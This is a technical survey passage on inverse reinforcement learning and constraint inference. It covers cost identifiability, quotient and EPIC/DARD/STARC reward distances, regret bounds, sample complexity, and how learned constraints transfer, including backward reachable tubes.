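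With several active constraints, the same derivation gives

Σ ξᵢcᵢ ∈ r − ∇f(μ) + U.

An observer can recover only the weighted sum of the costs from one expert, not the individual costs. For example, consider an entropy-regularised agent with τ = 1 in a single state with three actions and reward (0, 2, 2). If the second and third actions are each capped at 0.3, the agent chooses (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and the observer calculates the weighted sum as 2.29 × (0, 1, 1), up to a constant. A single joint cap of 0.6 on the two actions would produce the same behaviour, but it would also permit (0.4, 0.6, 0), which takes the second action twice as often as its separate cap allows. The earlier conclusion that one expert determines which policies are permitted therefore holds only if the observer knows that just one constraint is active, and a single expert's demonstrations don't show how many are.

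## Measuring the distance between recovered and true costs, 2020 to 2026

When a single constraint is active and the regulariser is steep, behaviour identifies its cost up to a member of U and a positive factor. A measure of how well a method has recovered the cost should not depend on either, but Euclidean distance depends on both. In the two-room process, the charge for each step in room 1, (0, 0, 1, 1), and the refundable entry fee, (0, 9, 0, −9), give every policy the same total, but the distance between them is √(9² + 1² + 10²) = √182, about 13.5. The zero cost is only √2, about 1.4, from the charge. If the charge is the true cost, a method that recovered the fee would therefore score much worse than one that returned the zero cost.

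### Distance between equivalence classes

The remedy is to measure how far apart two equivalence classes are. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the quotient norm, which is the length of the shortest member of a class:

‖[c]‖ = min over u in U of ‖c + u‖.

The quotient distance between two costs is the quotient norm of their difference. It is zero exactly when the costs differ by a member of U.

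The cost c is the sum of its projection onto U and a remainder c⊥ orthogonal to U. Adding a member u of U changes only the part in U, so by Pythagoras ‖c + u‖² is the squared length of the new part in U plus ‖c⊥‖². This is smallest when u cancels the projection, so the quotient norm ‖[c]‖ equals ‖c⊥‖.

Write A for the table E − γP. The projection of c onto U has the form Aη, and the remainder must be orthogonal to every column of A, so Aᵀ(c − Aη) = 0. Solving for η gives

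c⊥ = c − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀc.

AᵀA is invertible because Aη = 0 only when η = 0. For the two rooms, AᵀA has 1.82 on the diagonal and −1.8 elsewhere. For the cost (0, 0, 1, 1), η is (4.72, 5.28) and the remainder is (−0.472, 0.025, 0.472, −0.025). The refundable fee has exactly the same remainder.

The table compares five possible answers with the true cost (0, 0, 1, 1).

| Recovered cost | Ordinary distance | Quotient distance | Angle after projection |
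|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 9, 0, −9), refundable fee | 13.49 | 0 | 0° |
| (0, 0, 0, 0), nothing | 1.41 | 0.67 | undefined |
| (0, 0, 2, 2), double charge | 1.41 | 0.67 | 0° |
| (0, 0, 1, 0), charge for staying only | 1.00 | 0.50 | 35° |
| (0, 9, 0, 0), unrefunded fee | 9.11 | 4.51 | 86° |

The quotient distance limits how much the difference in expected cost between two policies can change when one cost function replaces another. The difference between the policies' occupancy measures is orthogonal to U, so only the remainders affect this change, which is at most the quotient distance times the distance between the occupancy measures. The quotient distance depends on the choice of U. If some states are unreachable, as with the locked room, U doesn't contain every undetectable change, so two costs may have a positive quotient distance even if it's impossible to distinguish them by observing behaviour.

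### Comparing directions

When constraints are hidden, the quotient distance can penalize a recovered cost that differs from the true cost only in scale. Doubling both the true cost and its threshold leaves the permitted policies unchanged, yet the doubled cost scores no better than the zero cost. Because a hidden cost is known only up to scale, the angle between the remainders of the true and recovered costs is often the better measure.

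The angle also limits how badly a new agent can break the true constraint. Suppose the agent has to keep its total under the recovered cost at or below the expert's total, and that the angle θ is at most 90 degrees. Subtract from the true cost c the multiple of the recovered cost that brings the remainders closest together. What is left has length ‖[c]‖ sin θ, and the part subtracted can't push the agent above the expert's total. So the agent's true total exceeds the expert's by at most

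‖μ − μᴱ‖ · ‖[c]‖ · sin θ.

This bound can be exact. The unregularised halfway expert in the two rooms, (0.5, 0.05, 0.45, 0), is consistent with both the charge for time in room 1 and the unrefunded fee, each with a threshold of 0.45. If the fee is the true cost but the observer chooses the charge for time, a new agent could leave room 0 with probability 10/11 at each step and leave room 1 as soon as it arrives. It would spend 0.45 of its time in room 1, which is within the recovered limit, but its fees would come to 4.5, ten times the true limit. The excess of 4.05 equals the bound.

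The opposite mistake makes the rule too strict. If the true cost is the charge for time and the observer chooses the fee, no policy that the fee permits breaks the true limit. However, within the triangle of occupancy measures, the area the fee permits is only a tenth of the area the true cost permits. The angle between the two costs is the same for both mistakes, so it can't be used to tell a dangerous error from an overcautious one.

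### EPIC: removing shaping without the dynamics

Researchers who learn rewards from people needed such measures earlier. They usually trained a policy on the learned reward and evaluated it under the true one. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, object that the policy can do badly because of problems in training, and can do well even when the learned reward is wrong. For example, if a user prefers place A to B and B to C, an agent that has learned to prefer A, then C, then B still goes to A. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, which the user likes least.

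Their alternative, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), compares the two reward functions directly. It works with rewards R(s, a, s′) that may depend on the next state, and first replaces each by a canonical form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ].

Here A is a random action, not the table above, and S and S′ are random states, all drawn independently from distributions that the user chooses. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R. If m is the average potential, the three expectations add γ²m − γΦ(s′), Φ(s) − γm, and γm − γ²m. These sum to Φ(s) − γΦ(s′), which cancels the shaping term, so the canonical form doesn't change.

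The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical forms over a chosen set of transitions, the coverage distribution, and converts it to the distance √((1 − ρ)/2). This distance runs from 0 for perfect correlation to 1 for perfect negative correlation, and positive rescaling doesn't change it. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes EPIC as invariant to scale, shift and shaping. EPIC is a pseudometric, meaning a distance that can be zero between two different rewards. It obeys the triangle inequality, so a benchmark's designers can measure once how far a stand-in that is quick to compute is from a true reward that is slow to compute, and use the stand-in from then on.

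The formula contains no transition probabilities. This makes EPIC suitable for rewards that must work in unknown environments, but it can also assign a nonzero distance to rewards that are equivalent in a particular environment. For example, the refundable entry fee can be defined in two ways. If the agent pays whenever it changes rooms, the EPIC distance to the charge for time is zero. If the agent pays for the action "move", even when it stays in the same room, the distance is 0.91 when all the distributions are uniform. The difference comes entirely from impossible transitions, such as a "move" that leaves the agent where it was. If coverage is restricted to the four transitions that can occur, the distance is zero.

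Gleave and colleagues prove that EPIC limits regret, the return lost under one reward by following a policy that is optimal for the other. Without the factor (1 − γ) in the returns, regret is at most

16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖ is the size of the reward on which the regret is measured. K is the largest factor by which either optimal policy visits a transition more often, at any time, than the coverage distribution does. With uniform coverage, K is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 8 for the two rooms. At γ = 0.9 the factor in front of ‖R‖D can then reach 1,280. For a reward between 0 and 1, whose discounted totals can't differ by more than 10, the guarantee is informative only when the EPIC distance is around 0.01 or less.

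The bound holds under any dynamics that satisfy the coverage condition, but there is no matching lower bound. Gleave and colleagues argue that no reward distance can have such a bound across arbitrary environments. If every action leads to a random state and rewards don't depend on the action, all policies do equally well and regret is always zero, however different the rewards are. But in that environment those rewards all lie in U, so the quotient distance between any two of them is also zero. A distance that takes the dynamics into account can therefore avoid the objection.

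### Using the dynamics: DARD and STARC

EPIC's impossible transitions cause a practical problem when the reward is a neural network. The network has learned from transitions that occur, and its output for others is close to arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. Their measure, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), draws next states from a model of the environment:

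C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″) ],

where S′ follows from s and S″ follows from s′. Shaping cancels as in EPIC, provided that S″ has the same distribution in both places. This requirement has a price. In the last term the agent appears to go from S′ to S″, although S″ is a successor of s′, so the transition may still be impossible. Wulfe and colleagues accept this because such transitions are much closer to real ones than EPIC's, and they found learned rewards fairly insensitive to the error.

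"Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions" proves that potential-based reward shaping does not change DARD. The evidence that a small DARD goes with a good policy comes from two simulated tasks, multi-agent navigation and control of a robot arm. For learned rewards in these tasks, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC did. DARD assumes that the dynamics will change little between learning and use, and EPIC's robustness to changed dynamics matters least in that case.

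In 2023, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a family of measures called STARC ("standardised reward comparison"), which fixes the dynamics from the start. To compare two rewards, each measure maps them to standard representatives of their equivalence classes, divides each representative by its length and takes the distance between the results. Projecting off U and then normalising gives one member of the family. STARC measures bound worst-case regret above and below, up to constants that depend on the environment. This regret is the largest loss in true reward from switching to a policy that the recovered reward rates at least as highly, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

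The unrefunded fee is an example of a large distance. After normalisation, it is 1.36 away from the charge for time, out of a possible 2. A policy that moves to room 1 and stays there incurs 0.9 in fees, as does a policy that enters room 1 about once every nine steps and leaves immediately. An observer who takes the fee to be the true cost therefore sees no harm in switching from brief visits to staying, but the switch raises the true cost from 0.09 to 0.9, an increase equal to 90 per cent of the whole range of true costs.

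### Regret and distance bound each other

For regularised agents, the quotient distance also gives bounds in both directions, with constants that can be written down. Let μ and μ′ be the optimal occupancy measures for the rewards r and r′, and let SubOpt(r′, μ) be the regularised return that an agent with reward r′ loses by behaving according to μ. Lemma 3.6 of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2024 paper is

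(σ/2) ‖[r] − [r′]‖² ≤ SubOpt(r′, μ) ≤ (1/(2η)) ‖[r] − [r′]‖².

The right-hand side is useful for planning because a reward close to the true one produces a nearly optimal policy. The left-hand side is useful for inference because, if the expert is nearly optimal for a recovered reward, that reward must be close to the true one in quotient distance.

The number η measures the minimum curvature of the regulariser f, and σ depends on the maximum curvature of f near the policies that the candidate rewards make optimal. The lemma also requires a steep regulariser and a positive lower limit ν_min on the time that any policy spends in any state. The second condition holds if the process can start in any state, but it fails in the two-room process as defined so far, because an agent can stay in room 0 forever.

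The proof starts from the Bregman divergence, which is the gap between a convex function and its tangent:

D(μ, μ′) = f(μ) − f(μ′) − ⟨∇f(μ′), μ − μ′⟩.

The suboptimality is ⟨r′, μ′ − μ⟩ − f(μ′) + f(μ). Since μ′ is optimal for r′ and f is steep, r′ equals ∇f(μ′) plus an element of U, whose inner product with μ′ − μ is zero. We can therefore replace r′ with ∇f(μ′), which shows that the suboptimality equals D(μ, μ′).

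The function f*(r) is the highest regularised return an agent can get with reward r. Its gradient at r is the optimal occupancy measure, and D(μ, μ′) equals the gap between f* at r′ and the tangent to f* at r, which expresses D in terms of rewards instead of occupancy measures. If f has curvature at least η, f* has curvature at most 1/η, which gives the upper bound. If the gradient of f changes at a limited rate in the relevant region, f* has at least some curvature in every direction outside U, which gives the lower bound.

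In the single-state example without the cap, with entropy regularisation and τ = 1, the true reward is (0, 2) and the recovered reward is (0, 1.10), a quotient distance of 0.64. An agent that follows the recovered reward takes the second action 75 per cent of the time instead of 88 per cent and loses 0.065 in regularised return. The curvature of f* between the two rewards gives a lower bound of 0.043 and an upper bound of 0.076 on this loss.

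The lower bound weakens quickly when rewards are large relative to τ. The rewards (0, 10) and (0, 12) are 1.41 apart, but both agents almost always take the second action, and exchanging their policies costs only about 0.00005. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's general constants for entropy reflect this. With n states, m actions, H = 1/(1 − γ), rewards of size at most R and a largest distance D between candidate rewards, they prove that the lemma holds with

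η = τν_min/H² and σ = ν_min exp(−2RH/τ) / (2Dn m^(2+H)),

provided that τ is smaller than D.

For two rooms with a uniform start, γ = 0.9, τ = 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, this gives η = 0.0005 and σ of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵. A variant of Tsallis entropy that is steep, unlike the sparse form, avoids the exponential and gives a σ about three million times larger, but still only about 5 × 10⁻⁹. These are worst-case guarantees, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open when better ones exist. The lemma establishes that near-optimality implies closeness, but its constants are too loose to give a useful bound on the distance in practice.

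The lower bound is false without steepness, so good performance no longer shows that the rewards are close. For example, with the squared-length regulariser, an agent with reward (0, 1) and an agent with reward (0, 50) both always take the second action. Neither loses anything by adopting the other's policy, although the quotient distance between their rewards is about 35. One upper bound still holds for any regulariser, or none. It limits the suboptimality to twice the quotient distance, not squared, so close rewards still lead to similar performance.

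The lemma also covers hidden constraints if the observer knows the reward r, because the expert behaves like an unconstrained agent with the penalised reward r − ξc. Two estimates of the weighted cost ξc differ by the same amount as the penalised rewards they give, so the quotient distance between the estimates can replace the distance between rewards in the lemma.

### Distance between whole feasible sets

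Another approach measures the error in the whole set of rewards that explain the behaviour, without choosing one. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) uses the Hausdorff distance between the true and recovered sets. This is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other, so it is small only if every reward in each set has a close match in the other.

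The agents considered here have a deadline and no regularisation. Their rewards lie between −1 and 1 and may change from step to step. The distance between two rewards is the largest absolute difference between corresponding entries. Without the bound on rewards, any error in the dynamics could make the Hausdorff distance infinite, because two subspaces that differ by even a slight angle move apart without limit.

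With the limit, small errors in the inputs cause small errors in the set. The Hausdorff distance is at most 2ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the largest value, over all steps and state-action pairs, of the number of steps remaining times the error in the dynamics. If the estimated policy is wrong about whether the expert ever uses an action, the formula adds 1 to that error before multiplying. With ten steps to go and an error of 0.01 in the transition probabilities, the bound is 0.18. The exact probability with which the expert chooses an action doesn't matter, because an optimal expert uses only optimal actions. But overlooking a rarely used action at the first of ten steps raises the bound to 1.8, close to the maximum possible distance of 2.

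Restricting the rewards to narrow the ambiguity can destroy this stability and make the recovered reward more sensitive to errors in the estimated dynamics. Suppose the reward may depend only on the state. The expert's action leads to a good state with a probability slightly above one half, and the alternative leads there exactly half the time. The expert's choice is then consistent with a reward of 1 in the good state and −1 in the bad one. If the estimated probability is slightly below one half, the expert seems to prefer the bad state, and the nearest reward that fits is at least 1 away from that one, however small the estimation error. Metelli and colleagues find similar jumps for rewards that stay the same over time and for rewards under which every suboptimal action must be worse by a fixed margin.

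They also prove how much data the task needs when the observer can query the environment and the expert in any state. With n states, m actions, a horizon of H steps, accuracy ε and failure probability δ, the number of queries must be at least of the order

H³nm (log(1/δ) + n) / ε².

Querying everything equally often achieves this up to logarithmic factors, so doubling the horizon requires about eight times as many queries.

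A Hausdorff distance of zero means that the observer has found the right set of feasible costs, but that set may be large. For the halfway expert, it includes both the charge for time and the unrefunded fee, which are 86 degrees apart.

### How the error shrinks with data

All the exact results assume that the observer knows the expert's policy. Having only a finite number of demonstrations adds error, which researchers have measured in different ways.

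The 2023 theory of constrained agents includes a guarantee for performance (Theorem 5.1). It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d features with entries of size at most R, and that the absolute weights add up to at most 1. An observer who wants to be within ε of the expert's regularised return with probability 1 − δ needs

N = (32R²/ε²) log(2d/δ) trajectories of length T = log(ε/(8R))/log γ.

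For a gridworld with 144 state-action pairs, one feature per pair, R = 1, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 27,700 trajectories of 42 steps. Reducing ε to 0.01 would take a hundred times as many. The guarantee applies to the policy computed from the recovered reward under the same constraints, and does not establish whether that reward is the true one.

Lemma 3.6 can turn a performance guarantee into one about the reward, at least for unconstrained agents, but the reward guarantee improves more slowly with data. In the 2024 analysis, the expert's suboptimality under the recovered reward falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is now the number of trajectories. The lemma bounds the quotient distance by a constant times the square root of that suboptimality, so the bound falls only as 1/n^(1/4), and halving it would take sixteen times as many trajectories.

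Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) estimate the reward directly in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*. They fit the expert's policy π by penalised maximum likelihood, which is behaviour cloning, and compute τ log π, one member of the equivalence class. They then project out U to get the class's least-squares representative. This projection is the same as the one above, except that its inner product weights each state-action pair by how often the expert visits it in the long run.

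For the entropy-regularised agent that receives 1 for staying in room 1, the unweighted representative is (−0.25, −0.22, 0.75, −0.28) and the weighted one is (−0.68, −0.63, 0.32, −0.74). Both belong to the true reward's class, but the weighted one averages zero over the agent's visits. Under this weighting, errors on rare actions count for little. The weighting is convenient for statistics, but a planner in a new environment may use the actions that the expert avoided.

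A projection never lengthens a vector, so the error in the representative is no larger than the error in τ log π. Belomestny and colleagues prove that when the policy class has a limited number of parameters and contains the expert's policy, the squared error falls as 1/N up to logarithmic factors, where N is the number of observed steps. The bound grows with the time the process takes to become nearly independent of its starting state, and it assumes that every candidate policy gives every action at least some fixed positive probability.

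Without a parametric form, how fast the error falls depends on the dimension of the state space. If the agent's Q-function has smoothness β, roughly the number of times it can be differentiated, and the state has k dimensions, the squared error falls as N^(−2β/(k + 2β)), again up to logarithmic factors. With β = 2, this is 1/√N in four dimensions and 1/N^(1/4) in twelve. A lower bound with the same exponent shows that no estimator can improve the exponent, even if it is given the member of U to add. When the dynamics are unknown, the projection also has to be estimated, which adds error.

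In May 2026, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour improved the rate for methods that search over rewards instead of policies. For rewards that are linear in known features, they show that the excess divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learner's falls as 1/n, whereas earlier guarantees for such methods fell as 1/√n. The squared error in the reward's weights also falls as 1/n, and a lower bound matches this rate up to logarithmic factors when the dynamics are deterministic and some reward in the class fits the expert. The result doesn't require the expert to visit every state. If no reward in the class fits exactly, the result still holds with the best approximation as the target.

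It achieves this by measuring the error in the weights with the Hessian of the training loss, the table of its second derivatives. A combination of features that doesn't affect behaviour has zero curvature, so errors in it add nothing to the measure, just as differences in U add nothing to the quotient norm. A combination that barely affects behaviour has little curvature, so errors in it add little. Some identifiable parts of a reward can therefore be harder to learn than others, despite the 1/n rate. In the uncapped single-state example with reward (0, 2), ten thousand observed choices give the difference between the two actions' rewards with a standard error of about 0.03. With reward (0, 10), the standard error is about 1.5, although the Hessian error is the same in both cases.

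When the reward r is known and the constraint is hidden, recovering the priced cost with a small error is not always enough to keep a new agent near or below the limit. The quotient error e in the priced cost comes entirely from τ log π, since the observer knows r. But the limit for a new agent depends on the direction of c, which shows only weakly in the data when the multiplier ξ is small. If the observer knows the expert's total under the recovered cost exactly and uses it as the threshold, the new agent's true cost can exceed the expert's by at most √2 e/ξ, because two occupancy measures are never more than √2 apart. For the two-room agent with the limit of 0.45, ξ is 1.01, so an error of 0.1 allows an excess of at most 0.14. If ξ were 0.1, the same error would give a bound of 1.4, which is more than any policy's total cost.

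## What constraint-learning methods recover in practice, 2020 to 2026

The researchers who built the first constraint-learning methods expected a constraint to be useful beyond the agent it was learned from. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a rule such as not hitting pedestrians is more natural as a strict prohibition than as a penalty in the reward. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Shehryar Malik, Usman Anwar and colleagues, argues that such rules should carry over to other agents because constraints are often part of the environment, like a speed limit that applies to every vehicle. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, make a similar point about tasks, since a kitchen robot should not break a plate whether it is making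 a sandwich or clearing the table.

Early experiments supported this expectation. Later work found that the learned constraint also depends on what the demonstrator wanted and on how quickly it could turn or stop.

### Prohibitions as sets

Most of these methods learn hard constraints, with costs c that are never negative and a threshold b of zero. Since μ has no negative entries either, ⟨μ, c⟩ ≤ 0 holds only if μ(s, a) is zero wherever c(s, a) is positive. A cost of 0.01 therefore forbids a state-action pair as completely as a cost of 1,000, so the constraint depends only on which pairs have a positive cost.

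Different constraint sets can still permit the same policies. In the two-room process, the agent starts in room 0, so a rule that forbids "move" there keeps it in room 0 forever. A rule that forbids both actions in room 1 has the same effect, because an agent that enters room 1 has no permitted action left. These rules are the strict versions of the entry fee and the charge for time in room 1, and no demonstration from this process can distinguish them.

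If the expert never breaks the rule, the forbidden set can't contain any pair that the expert used, but many sets meet that condition. The largest one forbids everything the expert did not do, so the learner could only copy the expert. Scobee and Sastry instead look for the smallest set that explains the data well.

Their method assumes that the reward is known and that the probability of a permitted trajectory is proportional to exp(β × total reward), where β measures how strongly the expert favours high-reward trajectories. Forbidden trajectories have probability zero. Forbidding a state-action pair the expert never used rules out the trajectories that contain it, which makes the demonstrations more likely. The algorithm starts with an empty set of forbidden pairs and repeatedly adds the one that increases this likelihood the most. Comparing all possible sets would be infeasible, since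 a gridworld with 144 state-action pairs has about 2 × 10⁴³ such sets.

Suppose three routes lead to a goal, with total rewards of 2, 1 and −3, and the expert takes the second route ten times out of ten. With β = 1 and nothing forbidden, the model gives the second route a probability of 0.27, and ten choices of it in a row a probability of about two in a million. Forbidding the first route raises these probabilities to 0.98 and 0.83. Forbidding the third route as well raises both to 1, so likelihood alone always favours forbidding more of the routes the expert didn't take. But this last step adds so little that a method designed to find a small set of prohibitions will skip it. The third route may still be forbidden in reality, because the expert had no reason to take it even if it was allowed.

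### From the Ant to other robots

Listing forbidden state-action pairs is impractical when states and actions are continuous, so Malik and colleagues train a neural network classifier ζ(s, a) whose output ranges from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (permitted). Training alternates between two steps. First, a learner maximises the known reward while avoiding pairs the classifier currently marks as forbidden. Then an update raises the classifier's output on the expert's pairs and lowers it on the learner's. These two changes cancel out once the learner behaves like the expert. Liu and colleagues describe the same alternation as the general pattern of ICRL.

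The training objective also rewards outputs close to 1, so that the network forbids as little as the data allow. This is the continuous version of choosing the smallest set. Malik and colleagues use a very small positive threshold rather than zero, because the network's outputs never quite reach 1 and a threshold of exactly zero would rule out every policy. They also note that their probability model is correct only for deterministic transitions.

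One of their tests is a small track on which driving onto a golden tile earns a reward of 3. An agent that optimizes only this reward moves back and forth on one tile, while the expert drives around the track as intended. The other tests use two simulated robots, HalfCheetah (18 state and 6 action dimensions) and Ant (113 and 8). Both earn reward for the distance they cover and can move backwards more easily than forwards, so the experimenters forbid all positions with x < −3.

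Malik and colleagues compare their method with two baselines. One is a classifier that learns to tell expert trajectories from those of an unconstrained agent. The other adapts GAIL, an imitation-learning method, by adding log ζ to the known reward. In the original environments, the classifier did much worse than the other two methods, which both reached the expert's level.

The methods differed more when Malik and colleagues transferred the constraint learned from the Ant to two new agents. One was a Point robot rewarded for circling the origin counter-clockwise at a distance of 10, so its ideal path crosses the forbidden region. The other was an Ant with two disabled legs. Only the agents trained with the ICRL constraint reached the expert's level. The agents trained with either baseline never broke the rule, but they earned less than agents trained without any constraint, even though a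 violation ended the episode. Malik and colleagues conclude that the baselines forbid too much. The GAIL variant had imitated the expert just as well in the original environment, so good imitation did not show that a method had found the right rule.

These results are encouraging, but the test conditions favoured transfer. The true rule was a straight line in space. For the Point robot, Malik and colleagues also had to retrain the classifier on the x and y coordinates alone, because the rest of the state describes the Ant's body. The learned rule therefore could not depend on the Ant's speed or leg positions.

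### Constraints that the expert had no reason to break

Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe all the costs that explain an expert with as few prohibitions as possible. They assume that the constraint is hard or, if it is soft, that the expert doesn't randomise. The feasible costs then have the form

c = ζA + (E − γP)Vᶜ.

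Here A(s, a) is the reward advantage, or how much more reward the expert would get by taking action a once in state s and then returning to its usual policy. In this formula, ζ is a non-negative scaling factor, not a classifier, and Vᶜ(s) is the expert's expected discounted total cost from s onwards.

The first term adds cost to actions the expert avoided even though they would have brought more reward. An avoided action with no reward advantage gets no extra cost, because the expert's reward already explains why the expert did not take it. The second term is a member of U.

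With a hard constraint, the expert never incurs any cost, so Vᶜ is zero and the shaping term disappears. All the cost then falls on the tempting actions. This holds only in states where the expert has a permitted way to continue. Yue, Li and Liu exclude states in which every action leads to a violation, because the expert has no policy there. This exclusion leaves out some of the ambiguity about where the cost belongs.

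In practice, the observer has to estimate the dynamics and the expert's policy. Write P̂ and Â for the estimated transition probabilities and advantages. Yue, Li and Liu prove that for every truly feasible cost there is an estimated feasible cost that differs from it, on each state-action pair, by at most

γ |(P − P̂)Vᶜ| + ζ |A − Â|.

The first term reflects errors in estimating the cost that follows an action. It is zero for hard constraints, but errors in the estimated dynamics P̂ still contribute through the advantages, which depend on future reward. The bound on |A − Â| multiplies the error that P̂ causes in the expected value of the next state by up to 2γ/(1 − γ), which is 18 at γ = 0.9.

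The factor ζ can be as large as the highest allowed cost divided by the smallest nonzero advantage. If costs go up to 1 and the smallest advantage is 0.1, ζ can be 10, and an error of 0.02 in an advantage can change the cost by 0.2. Prohibitions are therefore hardest to estimate when the expert gave up little reward to respect them.

Yue, Li and Liu also propose two strategies for collecting data. One explores where the error bound is largest, and the other considers only policies that could still be optimal. They compared both with four standard strategies in four gridworlds, where the environment replaced the agent's action with a random one 5 per cent of the time. The second strategy needed the fewest samples. The learned policies' rewards and costs approached the expert's, but in two gridworlds the inferred forbidden cells never fully matched the true ones. The missing cells did not affect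 which policy was best, so the smallest set of forbidden cells that explains the expert's behaviour does not include them. If the goal in a later task were behind one of these cells, a learner with the inferred constraint would have no reason to avoid that cell.

### States from which failure is inevitable

A method can also forbid more than the expert's rule does. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver who must get through a forest without hitting a tree. The failure set contains the states in which the car has already hit a tree. The backward reachable tube also contains every state from which the car can no longer avoid a collision, such as being one metre from a tree at high speed. This definition assumes worst-case disturbances, such as wind.

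Qadri and colleagues first prove that an expert who avoids the failure set and an expert who avoids the whole tube have the same optimal policies. Any trajectory that enters the tube ends in failure, so a policy that never fails never enters the tube. The tube contains the failure set, so a policy that stays out of the tube also never fails. Safe demonstrations therefore can't show which of the two sets the expert meant to avoid.

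Their main theorem goes further and states that an ideal constraint-learning method recovers the tube. The method starts with no constraint and trains a learner with an entropy bonus, which visits every state. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the learner's states from the expert's. The best classifier gives each state the score

log( learner's visit frequency / expert's visit frequency ).

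The score is infinite at exactly the states the expert never visits. An expert with the same entropy bonus visits every state outside the tube and none inside it, so the score is infinite exactly inside the tube.

The last step assumes that the expert can reach every safe state. A car inside a clearing completely surrounded by trees might be able to drive safely forever, but the method would forbid the clearing too, because no expert who starts outside could get there.

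To test the theorem without an ideal learner, Qadri and colleagues simulated a car and a circular obstacle of radius 1. The car's state was its position and heading. Its base forward speed was 0.6, and the controls could add or subtract up to 1.5 in an agile version and 0.7 in a less agile one. Turning rates had the same limits, and disturbances could push the car by up to 0.6 along each axis. The agile car can therefore back away from the obstacle at 0.9, faster than the disturbance can push it forwards, while the less agile car can reverse at only 0.1.

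For each car, Qadri and colleagues trained experts that knew where the obstacle was, then collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. They learned a constraint using the method of Kim, Swamy and colleagues and separately computed the true tube on a grid of 200 × 200 × 200 states. The learned constraint resembled the tube for both cars and was larger for the less agile car, which has the larger tube. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to parts of the state space that the demonstrations hardly covered. This is good evidence for one three-dimensional system, but it doesn't show how closely a learned constraint would match the tube of a robot with a hundred state dimensions.

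A derivation with four states connects the tube to the shaping subspace U. In state S, where the process starts, one action leads to state D and another to an end state, where the process remains at no cost. D always leads to the failure state F, and F leads to the end state. The cost is 1 in F and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. Let η(D) = −0.9, η(F) = −1, and η = 0 in the other two states. The corresponding member of U has the entries

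- 0 − 0.9 × (−0.9) = 0.81 for the action that enters D;
- −0.9 − 0.9 × (−1) = 0 in D;
- −1 − 0.9 × 0 = −1 in F;
- 0 everywhere else.

Adding these entries to the cost function removes the cost of 1 in F and adds a cost of 0.81 to the action that enters D. Failure happens two steps after that action, and 0.9² = 0.81, so every policy has the same total discounted cost under both functions. The expert's behaviour therefore can't show whether the expert objects to failing or to entering D.

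If a new environment adds an action in D that leads directly to the end state, entering D and escaping costs nothing under the original cost but still 0.81 under the charge on entering D. An agent that uses the entry charge may therefore give up a useful shortcut through D for no reason. The disagreement is more dangerous if the new environment instead has an action that leads straight from S to F, which costs 0.9 under the original cost but nothing under the entry charge.

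The same disagreement occurs between strict prohibitions:

| What the rule forbids | Entering D, no escape | Entering D, then escaping | Going straight from S to F |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| The action that enters D | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| D and F | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

All three rules explain the original expert equally well. The theorem of Qadri and colleagues predicts the third, the tube, which is too strict once there is an escape. A method that looks for the smallest set may return the second, which is unsafe if F becomes reachable by another path.

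Qadri and colleagues compare learning a tube instead of the failure set with learning a value function instead of a reward. Tubes and value functions both make planning easier in the original system because they already account for the consequences of actions, but this also ties them to that system's dynamics. The tube contains the failure set under any dynamics, so a new system that stays out of an exact tube always avoids failure, though it may not be able to stay out. The tube can also make the new system too cautious. An agile car that uses a less agile car's tube avoids places where it could still have turned in time.

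In the other direction, Qadri and colleagues show that the constraint of a fully agile system works well in less agile ones, because the fully agile system's tube is just the failure set. They expect a constraint from a moderately agile system to make a less agile one too cautious, but their assumptions imply otherwise. If the less agile system can't avoid entering the moderately agile system's tube, it will fail, because even the moderately agile system would fail from there. The transferred constraint therefore makes the less agile system avoid only states from which it could not have avoided failure anyway.

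Qadri and colleagues note that earlier experiments often used agile systems, which made the methods appear to recover the failure set itself. The transfer to the Ant with two disabled legs may also have succeeded partly because it went from a more capable robot to a less capable one.

### A separate constraint or a corrected reward

A constrained agent behaves like an unconstrained one whose reward includes a suitable penalty, so an observer can either learn a constraint or add a learned correction to the known reward. Researchers disagree about which is better, mainly because of how each performs in new environments.

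Yue and colleagues argue for learning a separate constraint rather than a reward correction, although this takes more samples according to their bounds. For hard constraints, they prove that every feasible cost learned in the old environment keeps the agent away from state-action pairs in the new one that break the rule and bring extra reward in both environments. A reward correction has no such guarantee, since a higher reward can outweigh it. However, the guarantee doesn't cover violations that offered the original expert no extra reward, such as forbidden cells like those that the smallest explanation missed in the 2024 gridworlds.

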